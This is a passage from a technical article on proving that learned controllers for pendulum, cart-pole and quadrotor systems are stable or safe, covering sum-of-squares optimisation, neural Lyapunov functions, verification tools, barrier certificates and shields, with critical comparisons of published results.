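Both effects appear with learned controllers. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods for training pendulum controllers, with separate controllers for torque limits of 8.15 and 1.02 mgl. Under the lower limit, the certified area within a checked box of area 576 was 22 percent smaller with one method (187 instead of 239) and 9 percent smaller with the other (458 instead of 505). For another pendulum, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) took the largest sublevel set inside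 the checked box as the certified region. Simulated trajectories from outside that region still converged, including some that started outside the box.

### Sum-of-squares optimisation

The hand proof worked because the mixed terms cancelled and a simple inequality dealt with the sine. Cart-pole has four state variables, and its equations are messier. Even for polynomials, deciding whether an expression is ever negative is NP-hard in general. Sum-of-squares optimisation instead tries to write the expression as a sum of squares, which is an easier problem. If it succeeds, the expression cannot be negative.

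Tedrake gives an example with two variables:

dx/dt = −x − 2y² and dy/dt = −y − xy − 2y³, with V = x² + 2y².

The rate at which V falls is

−dV/dt = 2x² + 8xy² + 8y⁴ + 4y².

The expression equals 2(x + 2y²)² + 4y², so it is positive everywhere except at the goal, even though the term 8xy² can be negative.

To find such a rewriting, a computer collects the building blocks into a list z = (x, y, y²) and looks for a symmetric matrix M such that −dV/dt = zᵀMz. If M has no negative eigenvalues, zᵀMz is a sum of squares. Here, the matrix with rows (2, 0, 4), (0, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 8) works. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of M, and the symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues form a convex set. The search is therefore a convex problem, which solvers handle efficiently and without getting stuck in local optima. The coefficients of V can be unknowns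 too, because dV/dt depends on them linearly. In this example, the solver also found the V given above.

Most controllers only work in a limited region, so the proof should require V to fall only where V ≤ ρ. To do this, the solver looks for another polynomial λ such that λ and

−dV/dt + λ(s)(V(s) − ρ)

are both sums of squares. Inside the region, V − ρ is zero or negative, so the term with λ cannot help to make the total positive, and −dV/dt has to be non-negative by itself. Outside, λ can make up for a V that rises.

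For instance, take dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x² and ρ = 1. Then −dV/dt = 2x² − 2x⁴, and choosing λ = 2x² makes −dV/dt − λ(ρ − V) equal to zero, which counts as a sum of squares. The certified region is the interval from −1 to 1, and it cannot be larger because the system also rests at x = 1 and x = −1.

If the solver finds no certificate, the system may still be stable. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A higher-degree V can help. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) used a fourth-degree V for a pendulum with a neural-network controller and certified a much larger region than other methods had. The search is no longer convex when V and λ are both unknown, because their coefficients multiply each other. Tedrake usually alternates between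 them, holding one fixed while improving the other, which often works but may miss the best answer.

The dynamics also have to be polynomial, but those of cart-pole contain sines and cosines. Tedrake shows that the dynamics of most robots can be made polynomial exactly, by treating sin θ and cos θ as two new variables and adding the equation sin² θ + cos² θ = 1. This does not work if the controller's force depends on θ itself, as in u = −1.2θ, because θ is not a polynomial in sin θ and cos θ. An engineer can then change the controller, for example by replacing θ with 2 sin(θ/2), or approximate the dynamics.

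### The stable cart-pole tree

Bastani and colleagues used sum-of-squares optimisation on cart-pole. Their first tree earned perfect reward without being stable, which is unsurprising given the rules of the task. According to *MoËT* (2019), which describes a later method for building policies from several trees, a full run lasts 200 steps, or four seconds at the standard step length. A policy can therefore earn perfect reward by keeping the pole upright while the cart drifts at half a metre per second. The run ends with the cart two metres from the centre, less than a second before it would pass the 2.4-metre limit.

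To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues let it apply any force up to a maximum, instead of choosing between two fixed pushes. They also replaced its teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes a controller from the equations of motion. The basic version, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), assumes linear dynamics and a cost that grows with the square of the distance from the goal and the square of the force. The best controller is then a linear function of the state, and the total future cost is a quadratic function of the state. This total falls as the system runs, because costs already incurred no longer count towards it. It is therefore a Lyapunov function for the linear system and a good first guess for the real one.

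The teacher looked 50 steps ahead and refined its plan three times. When every coordinate was within 0.05 of the goal, Bastani and colleagues replaced it with the plain LQR controller, which is faster. They used VIPER, the extraction algorithm from the Pong experiments, to copy the teacher into a tree with one question and two leaves, each containing a linear formula for the force. The new tree also scored 200.

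This tree gets its stability from a controller that was designed with full knowledge of the dynamics and without trial-and-error learning. Bastani and colleagues reply that a stability proof needs a model of the dynamics anyway. This is true, but the result still does not show that a policy trained for reward can be proved stable.

The proof itself covers the linear formula in the leaf that contains the goal, and it has two stages. The solver first finds a matrix P such that V = sᵀPs is a Lyapunov function for the linearised closed loop. It then looks for the largest ρ for which some quadratic function λ(s) ≥ 0 satisfies

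λ(s) · sᵀP f(s) + (ρ − V(s)) · ‖s‖² ≤ 0 for every s,

where ‖s‖² is the sum of the squares of the four state variables. Wherever V is below ρ, the second term is positive (except at the goal), so sᵀP f(s), which is half the rate of change of V, has to be negative. The sentence that explains this in the 2018 paper has its inequality signs reversed, but the formula is correct.

The solver took 3.9 seconds and found ρ = 3.75. According to Bastani and colleagues, the resulting certified region contains every state within 0.03 of the goal in each coordinate, meaning within 3 centimetres, 1.7 degrees, 0.03 metres per second and 0.03 radians per second. This box has 13 percent of the volume of the ±0.05 box from which their safety check started, although the certified region may extend beyond the smaller box.

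They also tried a method that checks the state space piece by piece. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume, which in four dimensions is roughly 5,600 times narrower in each direction. At the time, they knew of no other method that would work on a neural network.

The proof used a degree-5 Taylor approximation of the dynamics. For the sine alone, the error is at most θ⁷/5040, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 0.03 radians. But trajectories that start in the small box can leave it while staying in the region where V is at most 3.75, so a rigorous proof would have to bound the error over that whole region. Bastani and colleagues mention bounding the error but did not do it, so the figure of 0.03 is not fully proven. The approximation doesn't affect stability very close to the goal, because it has the same linear part as the true dynamics, and a stable linear part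 is enough to guarantee stability there.

### The gap at the leaf's edge

The tree uses the verified formula in only one of its two leaves, so Bastani and colleagues intersect the formula's certified region with that leaf. They state that this intersection is a region of attraction for the tree, but that doesn't follow in general. A trajectory can start in the intersection and cross into the other leaf, which uses a different formula for which nobody has shown that V decreases.

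The pendulum gives a counterexample. Suppose a tree uses u = −1.2θ − 0.1ω while θ is at most 0.1 radians and applies no torque beyond that. With no torque limit, the formula's certified region contains every state, so the intersection is every state with θ ≤ 0.1. If the pendulum starts at θ = 0.09 with ω = 1, it crosses the threshold after about a hundredth of a second, still moving outwards at more than 0.9 radians per second. The tree then applies no torque, and the pendulum falls.

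Choosing a smaller ρ closes the gap, because if the whole sublevel set lies inside the leaf, no trajectory that starts there can reach the other formula. When V = sᵀPs and the tree splits at sᵢ = t, the sublevel set fits if ρ is less than t² divided by the i-th diagonal entry of P⁻¹. This is easy to check once P and the split are known, but Bastani and colleagues do not say where their tree splits. If the region with ρ = 3.75 already fits inside the leaf, their claim about the box needs correcting only for the Taylor error. If it does not fit, a smaller region around the goal is still certified, provided that the split does not pass through the goal, but that region may not contain the whole box.

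*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) allows the sublevel set to extend beyond a region B and uses only the part inside B. From every state in that part, the next state must also be in B. Since V is lower at the next state, that state is in the same part. The part is therefore an invariant set, and every trajectory in it converges. For the tree, B would be the leaf.

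Their example is a two-dimensional system that multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. B is a square centred on the goal, and V is the squared distance from the goal. The largest sublevel set of V inside the square is a disc that covers 79 percent of the square. The new condition certifies the whole square, because every step from the square ends in the square.

In continuous time, the matching condition is that trajectories on the cut edge move inwards. For the pendulum tree, a sublevel set fits inside the leaf only if ρ is below about 0.083. The weaker condition allows ρ to rise to 0.088, because at θ = 0.1 every state with V below that value has a negative ω and is moving back towards the goal.

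Both conditions still certify only starting states in the leaf that contains the goal. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) covers more of the state space by combining many LQR controllers, each with its own verified region, so that a trajectory passes from one region to the next until it reaches the goal. Its tree is a network of planned paths rather than a decision tree, but Bastani and colleagues suggest combining regions in the same way to extend their own result.

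## Can stability be proved for a neural-network policy?

The stable cart-pole tree of 2018 used a single linear formula near the goal, which sum-of-squares optimisation can handle. A ReLU network is also made of linear pieces, but it can have a great many, and a trajectory may cross dozens on its way to the goal. Networks therefore need a different way to find a Lyapunov function and check that it decreases from every state. Most researchers now train the policy and the Lyapunov function together. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* introduced this approach in 2021 for the case where both are neural networks.

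### Training on violations

The Lyapunov conditions must hold in every state, but a program can only train on finitely many. Random states stop being useful once the networks are nearly right, because the remaining violations may occupy a tiny part of the state space. Counterexample-guided training searches for those violations and trains on them. Wu and colleagues did this for cart-pole in five steps:

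1. Start from a policy that already works near the goal. For cart-pole, this is an LQR controller.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train a first version of the Lyapunov function V.
3. Search for violations. The program picks random states and repeatedly shifts each one in the direction that most increases the change in V over the next step, without leaving the box that the proof should cover.
4. Add the violating states to the training data and adjust both networks.
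5. After a number of rounds, run a verifier on the whole box. If it finds a violating state, that state stays in the training data for good and training continues. If it proves that there is none, the program stops.

The main quantity that training reduces in step 4 is

max(0, V(f(s, π(s))) − V(s) + η),

which is zero wherever V falls by at least η in one step.

The search in step 3 is fast, though it cannot prove anything. When Wu and colleagues used the verifier instead to find all the violations, training for an inverted pendulum took more than 300 seconds, up from 8. On a path-tracking task, in which a car follows a circular track, the success rate fell from 100 to 10 percent.

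The loop also needs a good starting point. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced the LQR start with a first stage of training. On cart-pole, every run that used both the first stage and the loop ended in a proof. The loop alone produced no policy that passed even a test with simulated trajectories, while the first stage alone produced policies that always passed that test but never passed verification.

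Because the loop changes the policy until a proof succeeds, its success doesn't show that a policy trained only for reward is stable. Wu and colleagues came closest to showing this on path tracking, where they also tried starting the loop from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The certified region then averaged 9 in area, compared with 8 when they started from LQR. But the reward increased as the car got closer to the goal state, so the policy had been trained directly for convergence, and the loop still changed it afterwards.

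### Three ways to check every state

The verifier has to show that no state in the box, apart from the goal, satisfies V(f(s, π(s))) ≥ V(s).

One option is dReal, a solver for formulas that may contain sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. It uses intervals to bound the values each expression can take over a box of inputs, discards boxes that cannot contain a violation, and splits the rest into smaller ones. dReal can take the equations of motion as they are, but it becomes much slower when a formula combines the dynamics with two networks. In one cart-pole run, NLC, a 2019 method that uses dReal during training, completed 167 checks in two hours without finding a stable policy.

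A ReLU unit has only two linear pieces, so mixed-integer programming can describe it exactly, using linear constraints and a 0-or-1 variable that selects the piece. It can't describe the sines and cosines in the dynamics exactly. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* replaced the dynamics with a third network, so its proofs apply to that network rather than to the true dynamics. Wu and colleagues instead divided the box into cells and enclosed the true dynamics in each cell between two linear functions. If the solver reports a violation that doesn't occur under the true dynamics, they divide the cell again.

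The fastest of the three is bound propagation with splitting, as in the verifier α,β-CROWN. It propagates linear upper and lower bounds through every operation in the networks and the dynamics to get a guaranteed limit on how much V can rise anywhere in the box. If the limit is too loose to prove that V falls, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. GPUs can process many of these boxes at once.

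A single ReLU unit shows how the bounds work. Suppose it computes h = max(0, z) with z = 2θ − ω + 0.1, and that θ and ω both lie between 0 and 0.2. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives a rule for bounding z from the centres and radii of the input intervals. At the centres, θ = ω = 0.1, so z = 0.2. The radius of z is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight: 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. So z lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and h between 0 and 0.5.

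A mixed-integer solver puts these limits into constraints with an extra variable r and a switch a that is 0 or 1:

h = z + r, 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5a, 0 ≤ r ≤ 0.1(1 − a).

If a = 1, r must be zero and h equals z. If a = 0, h is zero and z cannot be positive. The two cases describe the unit exactly.

Bound propagation replaces the switch with two straight lines, one above the unit's graph, h ≤ (5/6)(z + 0.1), and one below it, such as h ≥ 0. The upper line's largest error is 0.083, at z = 0. If the verifier cuts the box at θ = 0.1, z is always positive in the upper half, so h = z and the error disappears. In the lower half, z ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 and the upper line's largest error falls to 0.075. After further cuts, errors remain only in the pieces where z changes sign.

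Linear bounds work much better than plain intervals because they preserve how each quantity depends on the state. Suppose a system moves from s to 0.9s, with V = |s|. If s is between 1 and 2, V is between 1 and 2 now and between 0.9 and 1.8 after the step. The intervals alone allow V to rise from 1 to 1.8. Linear bounds keep s in the formula, so the change in V is 0.9s − s = −0.1s, which is at most −0.1.

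Shi and colleagues used this calculation during training. Their program adjusts the networks to improve the guaranteed bounds as well as the values at individual states, and it splits the box into smaller pieces as it trains. For cart-pole, training ended with 3.8 million pieces, 99.95 percent of which already passed. Verification took 68 seconds from scratch, but 2.7 seconds when α,β-CROWN started from the pieces made in training.

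### The cart-pole results

The table compares the volumes of the regions that these methods certified for cart-pole.

| Policy | Volume | Successful runs | Time | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.021 on average, 0.045 at best | All | Up to 1.6 hours, with training | Steps of 0.05 s |
| Shi and colleagues, as they report it | 1.35 | Not stated | 68 s or 2.7 s to verify | Steps of 0.05 s |
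| Shi and colleagues, rerun by Li and colleagues | 0.93 | 1 of 5 | Not stated | Steps of 0.05 s |
| Li and colleagues | 306 on average | 5 of 5 | 76,443 s (21 hours) to verify | Continuous |

Shi and colleagues measured a volume of 0.037 for the policy that Wu and colleagues released. Their own figure of 1.35 comes from the 2026 version of their paper. For cart-pole they used a quadratic V, so only the policy is a neural network.

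The unit for these volumes is the product of metres, metres per second, radians and radians per second. A four-dimensional cube with a volume of 0.021 has sides of 0.38, and one with a volume of 306 has sides of 4.2. The 2025 region therefore has about 15,000 times the volume of the 2023 region but is, on average, 11 times as wide in each direction.

All three groups used almost the same physical model, with a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg weight at the end of a 1-metre pole, a force limit of 30 newtons, and gravity of either 9.8 or 9.81 m/s². None of the results applies to the standard cart-pole task, which has a different pole and allows only pushes of exactly 10 newtons.

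Two other differences matter more. Wu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues looked for regions inside a box of ±1, which has a volume of 16, so neither could have found a region with a volume of 306. Li and colleagues started with a box of ±0.4 and let it grow during training to a volume of about 48,000. Their proof also assumes that the policy adjusts the force continuously. A pole turning at 10 radians per second moves half a radian in 0.05 seconds, so a policy that acts only every 0.05 seconds might not be stable over the whole region.

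Li and colleagues also tried dReal on their cart-pole networks and got no answer. dReal finished on systems with two state variables, but α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster. In the most extreme case, α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds and dReal took almost 11 hours.

### Zubov's equation

When Li and colleagues kept the growing box but picked training states at random, every cart-pole run failed, so the bigger box alone does not explain the larger region. The certified region fills less than 1 percent of the final box, so random states almost always lie outside it and the networks learn little about the inside.

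Their solution uses an equation by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov. Suppose a function W is zero at the goal, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set A, and approaches 1 at the edge of A. Suppose also that it satisfies

∇W(s) · f(s) = −Ψ(s)(1 − W(s)),

where Ψ is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Then A is exactly the region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function shows only that some set is part of that region.

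For the system dx/dt = −x + x³ from the previous section, W = x² solves the equation with Ψ = 2x², since both sides equal −2x²(1 − x²). W reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, which are the ends of the region of attraction.

For other systems, one solution is

W(s) = tanh(a ∫ ‖s(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral follows the trajectory from s onwards, and a and p are positive constants. If the trajectory converges quickly, the integral is small. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Simulating every trajectory to the end would take too long, so Li and colleagues simulate for a short time T and let the network estimate the rest:

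W(s) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ ‖s(t)‖ᵖ dt + artanh W(s(T))).

The program then uses the network's current estimate of W to choose training states. It takes one batch from inside the estimated region and another from where W is close to 1. From time to time, it simulates trajectories from inside the region and enlarges the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit.

The trained network solves Zubov's equation only approximately. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because α,β-CROWN checks the usual condition that the function falls along every trajectory. A poor approximation would only shrink the certified region or make the proof fail.

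### The zone around the goal

Nearly all of these proofs leave out a small zone around the goal. V decreases by less and less as the state approaches the goal, and eventually the decrease is smaller than the error in the verifier's bounds. In the example with s and 0.9s, a proof by intervals works on a piece from a to b only if 0.9b is less than a. Covering the states from 2 down to 0.1 takes 29 pieces, and going down to 0.01 takes 51. No finite number of pieces reaches zero. Linear bounds solve this example, but they also have errors with curved dynamics and units that switch near the goal.

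Wu and colleagues prove that V falls by at least a fixed amount ζ per step outside the zone where all coordinates are smaller than 0.1. A trajectory from the certified region must therefore reach this zone within about V(s₀)/ζ steps, since V would otherwise become negative.

V may rise inside the zone, so the trajectory can leave again. Wu and colleagues prove that it stays close to the goal if the zone is small enough. The zone's half-width, multiplied by a constant that depends on how strongly the policy and the dynamics amplify a deviation, must fit inside the checked box. For the LQR controller from which their cart-pole training starts, that constant is at least 77, so the box would have to be at least ±7.7, but theirs is ±1. Training changes the policy, and they don't report the constant for the final one. The theorem is also very conservative. With the same LQR gains and linearised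 dynamics, no coordinate can go from inside the zone to more than 0.34 in one step, so checking that step directly might work. Still, for cart-pole the published argument shows that trajectories reach the zone but does not clearly show that they stay near it.

Li and colleagues improve on this by excluding a sublevel set of V instead of a box, and proving that trajectories enter the set in finite time and never leave. In their cart-pole example, the excluded set has a volume of 0.0154, almost ten times that of the 2023 zone. But it takes up only about 0.005 percent of the average certified region, while the 2023 zone takes up about 8 percent of its own.

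Neither proof shows that the pole comes to rest at the goal, because a trajectory could circle inside the excluded zone forever. Ledesma Martin and Pauli call this weaker guarantee practical stability, as opposed to asymptotic stability. It is enough for many machines, provided the zone is smaller than the error they can tolerate. A zone of 0.1 on cart-pole allows the pole to lean by almost 6 degrees.

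The proof for the 2018 tree covers only the goal and a box of ±0.03 around it. This box lies inside the zone that Wu and colleagues leave out and has less than a hundredth of that zone's volume. Even if both proofs applied to the same policy, they would leave a gap between 0.03, where the local proof ends, and 0.1, where the other starts. Without such a gap, the two kinds of proof could in principle be combined, with one showing that the state gets close to the goal and the other covering its behavior from there.

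### Was the 2023 proof the first?

Wu and colleagues say their method is the first to automatically produce a provably stable controller for cart-pole, but Bastani and colleagues had already certified a decision-tree policy for cart-pole with an automatic solver in 2018. The gaps in the 2018 proof, such as an approximation error they didn't bound, affect the size of the region where stability is certified. They don't affect stability close to the goal, as long as the tree doesn't split exactly at the goal. LQR has provided that kind of local guarantee automatically for decades.

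The comparisons in the 2023 paper don't rule out the older methods either. Wu and colleagues used dReal to check an LQR controller on states between 0.1 and 0.16 from the goal, and it found a violation. For states between 0.1 and 0.15, it returned no result within two hours. It also timed out on a controller from sum-of-squares optimisation. A timeout doesn't show whether a controller is stable, and none of these tests covered states closer than 0.1 to the goal, where the 2018 proof applies. The claim is more convincing if limited to neural-network policies and to proofs that account for all the error in approximating the dynamics.

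### Proofs for goals that were not equilibria

Leaving out a zone can hide a serious mistake. A system can converge to a goal only if the goal is an equilibrium, a state the system stays in once it arrives. To stay on a circular track, for example, a car has to keep its wheels turned. Li and colleagues found that the code for NLC uses a controller whose output at the goal is always zero, so a car that is exactly on the track steers straight ahead and leaves it.

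They also tested the controllers released with another method, and none gave the right output at the goal. One controlled an object that moves along a line without friction. The controller should apply no force at the goal, but it applied 0.37, more than a third of the maximum, which pushes the object away. V can still fall everywhere outside an excluded zone, so a verifier that skips the zone may not detect this error. Such a proof can show at most that the system converges to the zone.

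This mistake is easy to prevent. If φ is the policy network, s* the goal and u* the force that keeps the system there, Yang and colleagues use

π(s) = φ(s) − φ(s*) + u*,

cut off at the force limits. Whatever the network's weights are, the output at the goal is u*.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues claimed a first for a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft as well as for cart-pole. Yang and colleagues found a different problem in the aircraft result. According to Shi and colleagues, it was an implementation error, and the training no longer worked once the error was fixed.

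Yang and colleagues also object that earlier methods, including the one from 2023, certify regions that trajectories might leave, because a single step can jump over the edge of the checked box. At least as described, the 2023 method avoids this. Wu and colleagues discuss the problem and choose their region so that V is lower throughout it than at any state outside the box that a single step could reach.

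### Lyapunov functions with a fixed shape

A Lyapunov function must be positive away from the goal and decrease along trajectories. Researchers can build the first property into the network so that the verifier only has to check the second. Yang and colleagues do this by defining V as the sum of |φ(s) − φ(s*)|, which is never negative, and a weighted distance from the goal, which is positive everywhere except at the goal.

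Two papers from 2026 restrict the shape of V further. In the more successful design that Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested, called a PLNet, V is

V(s) = ½‖G(s) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore always lies between ½μ²‖s‖² and ½ν²‖s‖². On an inverted pendulum, the certified region had an average area of 132, compared with 60 for a quadratic V and 40 for an ordinary network. The PLNet passed verification on the first attempt in every run, whereas the ordinary network needed more than five attempts on average.

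Path tracking gave a less clear result. The PLNet was slightly ahead at first, with 13.6 against 12.1 for the quadratic V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then extended the checked box as far as the proof allowed, without retraining, and the quadratic V reached 55.8 and the PLNet 24.2. On both tasks, the PLNet did best when ν was only twice μ, the tightest limit they tried. A flexible V does not always seem to be an advantage, at least on systems with two state variables, the only kind they tested.

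The other paper, *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), addresses a way training can get stuck. Its example is V = x² + sin²(πx), which is positive away from the goal but has a second dip at about x = 0.9. Training rewards the policy for moving downhill on V, so the policy may steer the system into the dip and leave it there. V cannot fall at the bottom of a dip, whatever the policy does, but the training data may not contain that exact state, so the measured loss can be zero even though the policy has failed.

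PolarNet rules out such dips by setting V(s) = ‖Ψ(s)‖², where Ψ is a smooth, invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. (This Ψ is unrelated to the one in Zubov's equation.) V is then a smoothly distorted bowl with a single lowest point. In a simulated system that Zhong and colleagues constructed for the purpose, an existing method failed with its usual network and succeeded with PolarNet. They did not formally verify the result. PLNets, which date from 2024, cannot have a second dip either, because G never shrinks distances by more than a factor of μ, although Zhong and colleagues describe PolarNet as the first design for Lyapunov functions with this property.

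### More than four state variables

The number of pieces to check grows quickly with the number of state variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for cart-pole, which has four variables, and a trillion for a system with twelve. α,β-CROWN started from the pieces made in training, and the table shows how many more it examined for four of the policies that Shi and colleagues verified.

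| System | Variables | Further pieces | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, low torque limit | 2 | 14,196 | 2.2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 17,940 | 2.7 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 154 million | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 2.7 billion | 0.8 hours |

In the last row, the policy receives readings from a distance sensor instead of the true state, and a second network estimates the state from them. The four estimation errors count as extra variables. The certified region has a volume of only about a millionth, the same as an eight-dimensional cube with sides of 0.18. The policies are also small, with eight units in each hidden layer.

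Continuous time is harder, because the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the dynamics, and linear bounds handle products poorly. Li and colleagues could not prove convergence for any of their three systems with six variables, though a search by gradient descent found no violations. They did prove that the planar quadrotor's trajectories never leave one particular sublevel set. This required checking only a thin layer at the set's edge, which took 58 hours.

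They report a volume of 6.6 million for the quadrotor's region, in which a search found no violation. Shi and colleagues report a volume of 54, but they prove convergence in discrete time for their region.

For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, a system with twelve variables, longer searches often still found states where the candidate Lyapunov function V does not fall, so V is not valid for that region. Li and colleagues instead simulated more than a million trajectories from the region, and all of them converged. If the starting states were independent random samples, this shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three in a million fail to converge.

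## Can a policy be proved safe without being proved stable?

A policy can be proved safe without being proved stable, because a system that drifts or oscillates forever can still avoid every bad state. Suppose a controller can only move a quantity s by exactly 0.3 per step, and always moves it towards zero. From s = 0.1 it alternates between −0.2 and 0.1, so it never converges and no Lyapunov function can exist. But if s starts between −0.3 and 0.3 it stays there, because a step of 0.3 towards zero can't overshoot zero by more than 0.3. If only values beyond ±0.6 are bad, this controller is safe for all time.

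Proving that a learned policy is safe takes more elaborate methods. A verifier can either follow the set of possible states forward in time or look for a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones.

### Reachability analysis

In reachability analysis, the verifier encloses the starting states in a box, computes a range that contains every action the policy could take there, and then computes a new box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this from each new box and checks that no box overlaps the bad states.

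The pendulum from the hand proof, with its controller u = −1.2θ − 0.1ω, shows how this can go wrong. In steps of 0.05 seconds, its equations become

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.05ωₜ and ωₜ₊₁ = 0.867ωₜ + 0.981 sin θₜ + 1.333uₜ.

Let θ and ω both start between −0.05 and 0.05, and count any tilt beyond 12 degrees (0.209 radians) as bad.

1. In the starting box, the torque u is at most 1.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065 in either direction. The next θ is therefore within ±0.0525. Since sin θ is never larger in size than θ, the next ω is within ±(0.867 × 0.05 + 0.981 × 0.05 + 1.333 × 0.065) = ±0.179.
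2. In the new box, the torque is at most 0.081. The same calculation puts θ within ±0.061 and ω within ±0.315.

The range of ω is now six times as wide as at the start. The box keeps growing by about a third per step, and on the seventh step it includes tilts of 0.245 radians, which are unsafe, so the calculation proves safety for only six steps, or 0.3 seconds. The true pendulum never tilts more than about 0.053 radians from any of these starting states.

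Most of the error comes from bounding the torque separately. The boxes include cases where the pendulum leans right and the motor pushes it further right, although this controller always pushes against the tilt. If the verifier substitutes the formula for u before computing bounds, gravity and the controller's response partly cancel, and the proof holds for 18 steps. The linear bounds described in the previous section do the same for neural networks.

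The proof still fails at step 19 because the true set of states soon becomes slanted, and a box around it includes corners that no trajectory reaches. The box for the next step must then also contain every state that could follow from those corners. Splitting the starting box into four smaller ones extends the proof by about eight steps here.

### Ten steps or all future time

A finite-horizon proof covers only a fixed number of steps. One example is the ten-step cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues, which Z3 completed in 1.5 seconds. They wrote all ten steps as one formula, as they did for Pong, instead of using boxes. Errors therefore could not build up from step to step, and the proof is exact for the linear model it used.

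The proof is hard to extend to longer runs. A tree with a single question was enough for a perfect score on this task. Such a tree allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of pushes in ten steps, but about 10⁶⁰ in a full run of 200, and Z3 is not guaranteed to rule out all of those in a reasonable time. Bastani and colleagues suggested finding an invariant set, which would remove the limit on the number of steps, and enclosing the true dynamics between piecewise linear bounds, which would remove the error of the linear model.

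Reachability analysis finds an invariant set when the reachable states stop spreading. Suppose all the boxes for step k + 1 lie inside the boxes for step k. Then a system that starts in the step-k boxes will be in them at every later step. If the system also reaches no bad state up to and including the move from step k to step k + 1, it is safe forever.

A single box can never do this for the pendulum, because at the corner where θ and ω are both at their maximum, the pendulum is still moving outwards and its next angle is outside the box. A collection of small boxes can leave that corner out.

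### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate gives a proof for unlimited time without following any trajectories. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it as a function B with three properties:

- B(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 at every bad state.
- B(f(s, π(s))) ≤ λB(s) at every state that is not bad, for some constant λ between 0 and 1.

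A trajectory starts where B is zero or negative. If B(s) ≤ 0, then λB(s) ≤ 0, so B is also zero or negative at the next state. The same argument applies at every step, so B never becomes positive and the trajectory never reaches a bad state.

For the controller that moves s by 0.3, B = |s| − 0.3 works with λ = 0. From every state within ±0.6, the next state is within ±0.3, where B is at most zero.

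| | Lyapunov function | Barrier certificate |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | Zero | No condition, and no goal needed |
| At other states | Positive | At most zero at the starts, positive at bad states |
| Along trajectories | Falls at every step | May rise, but not from zero or below to above zero |
| Proves | Convergence to the goal | No bad state at any time |

The third condition in Lv and colleagues' proof stops B from increasing along trajectories only when λ = 1, though they state this without the restriction. In the example, B rises from −0.2 to −0.1 as s moves from 0.1 to −0.2, and the proof is still valid.

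A Lyapunov function V often provides a barrier certificate too. If V is at most ρ at every starting state and greater than ρ at every bad state, then B = V − ρ meets the barrier conditions wherever V decreases. But a system with a barrier certificate does not always have a Lyapunov function. The controller that moves s by 0.3 has the first but not the second.

Researchers can train a neural network to serve as B and then check it, much as they do for Lyapunov functions. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) merged the two stages by computing the training loss over whole sets of states, so that a loss of zero is a proof. In continuous time, the third condition involves the gradient of B. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that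 a ReLU network has no gradient where a unit switches on or off, so the usual test does not apply there. Marzari and colleagues say in their survey that learned certificates shift the work of verification but do not remove it.

Lv and colleagues started with policies that had verified neural barrier certificates, then added new obstacles. Their method draws a box around each new obstacle and leaves the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it looks for a local certificate by first adjusting the old one. If that fails, it changes the policy too, and if that also fails, it retrains both within the box. It also checks the values of the two certificates wherever a trajectory can enter or leave the box, so that no trajectory can cross from a state that one certificate allows to a state that the other does not.

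In tests on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the method restored the proof in every case, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long on average when it worked. The repaired policies earned 16.2 percent less reward than the originals. The proof takes the obstacle's position as given, so it depends on the accuracy of the cameras or other sensors that locate it.

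### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a bad state. The policy itself can be unsafe, since the guarantee applies to the policy and the shield together.

A shield must identify the states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as the failure states themselves, so checking one step ahead is not enough. For example, a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. With 24 metres left, no action causes a crash within the next second, but the crash is already unavoidable. The shield also needs a dynamics model to predict each action's effect, an accurate reading of the current state, and a backup action that works whenever it rejects the policy's choice.

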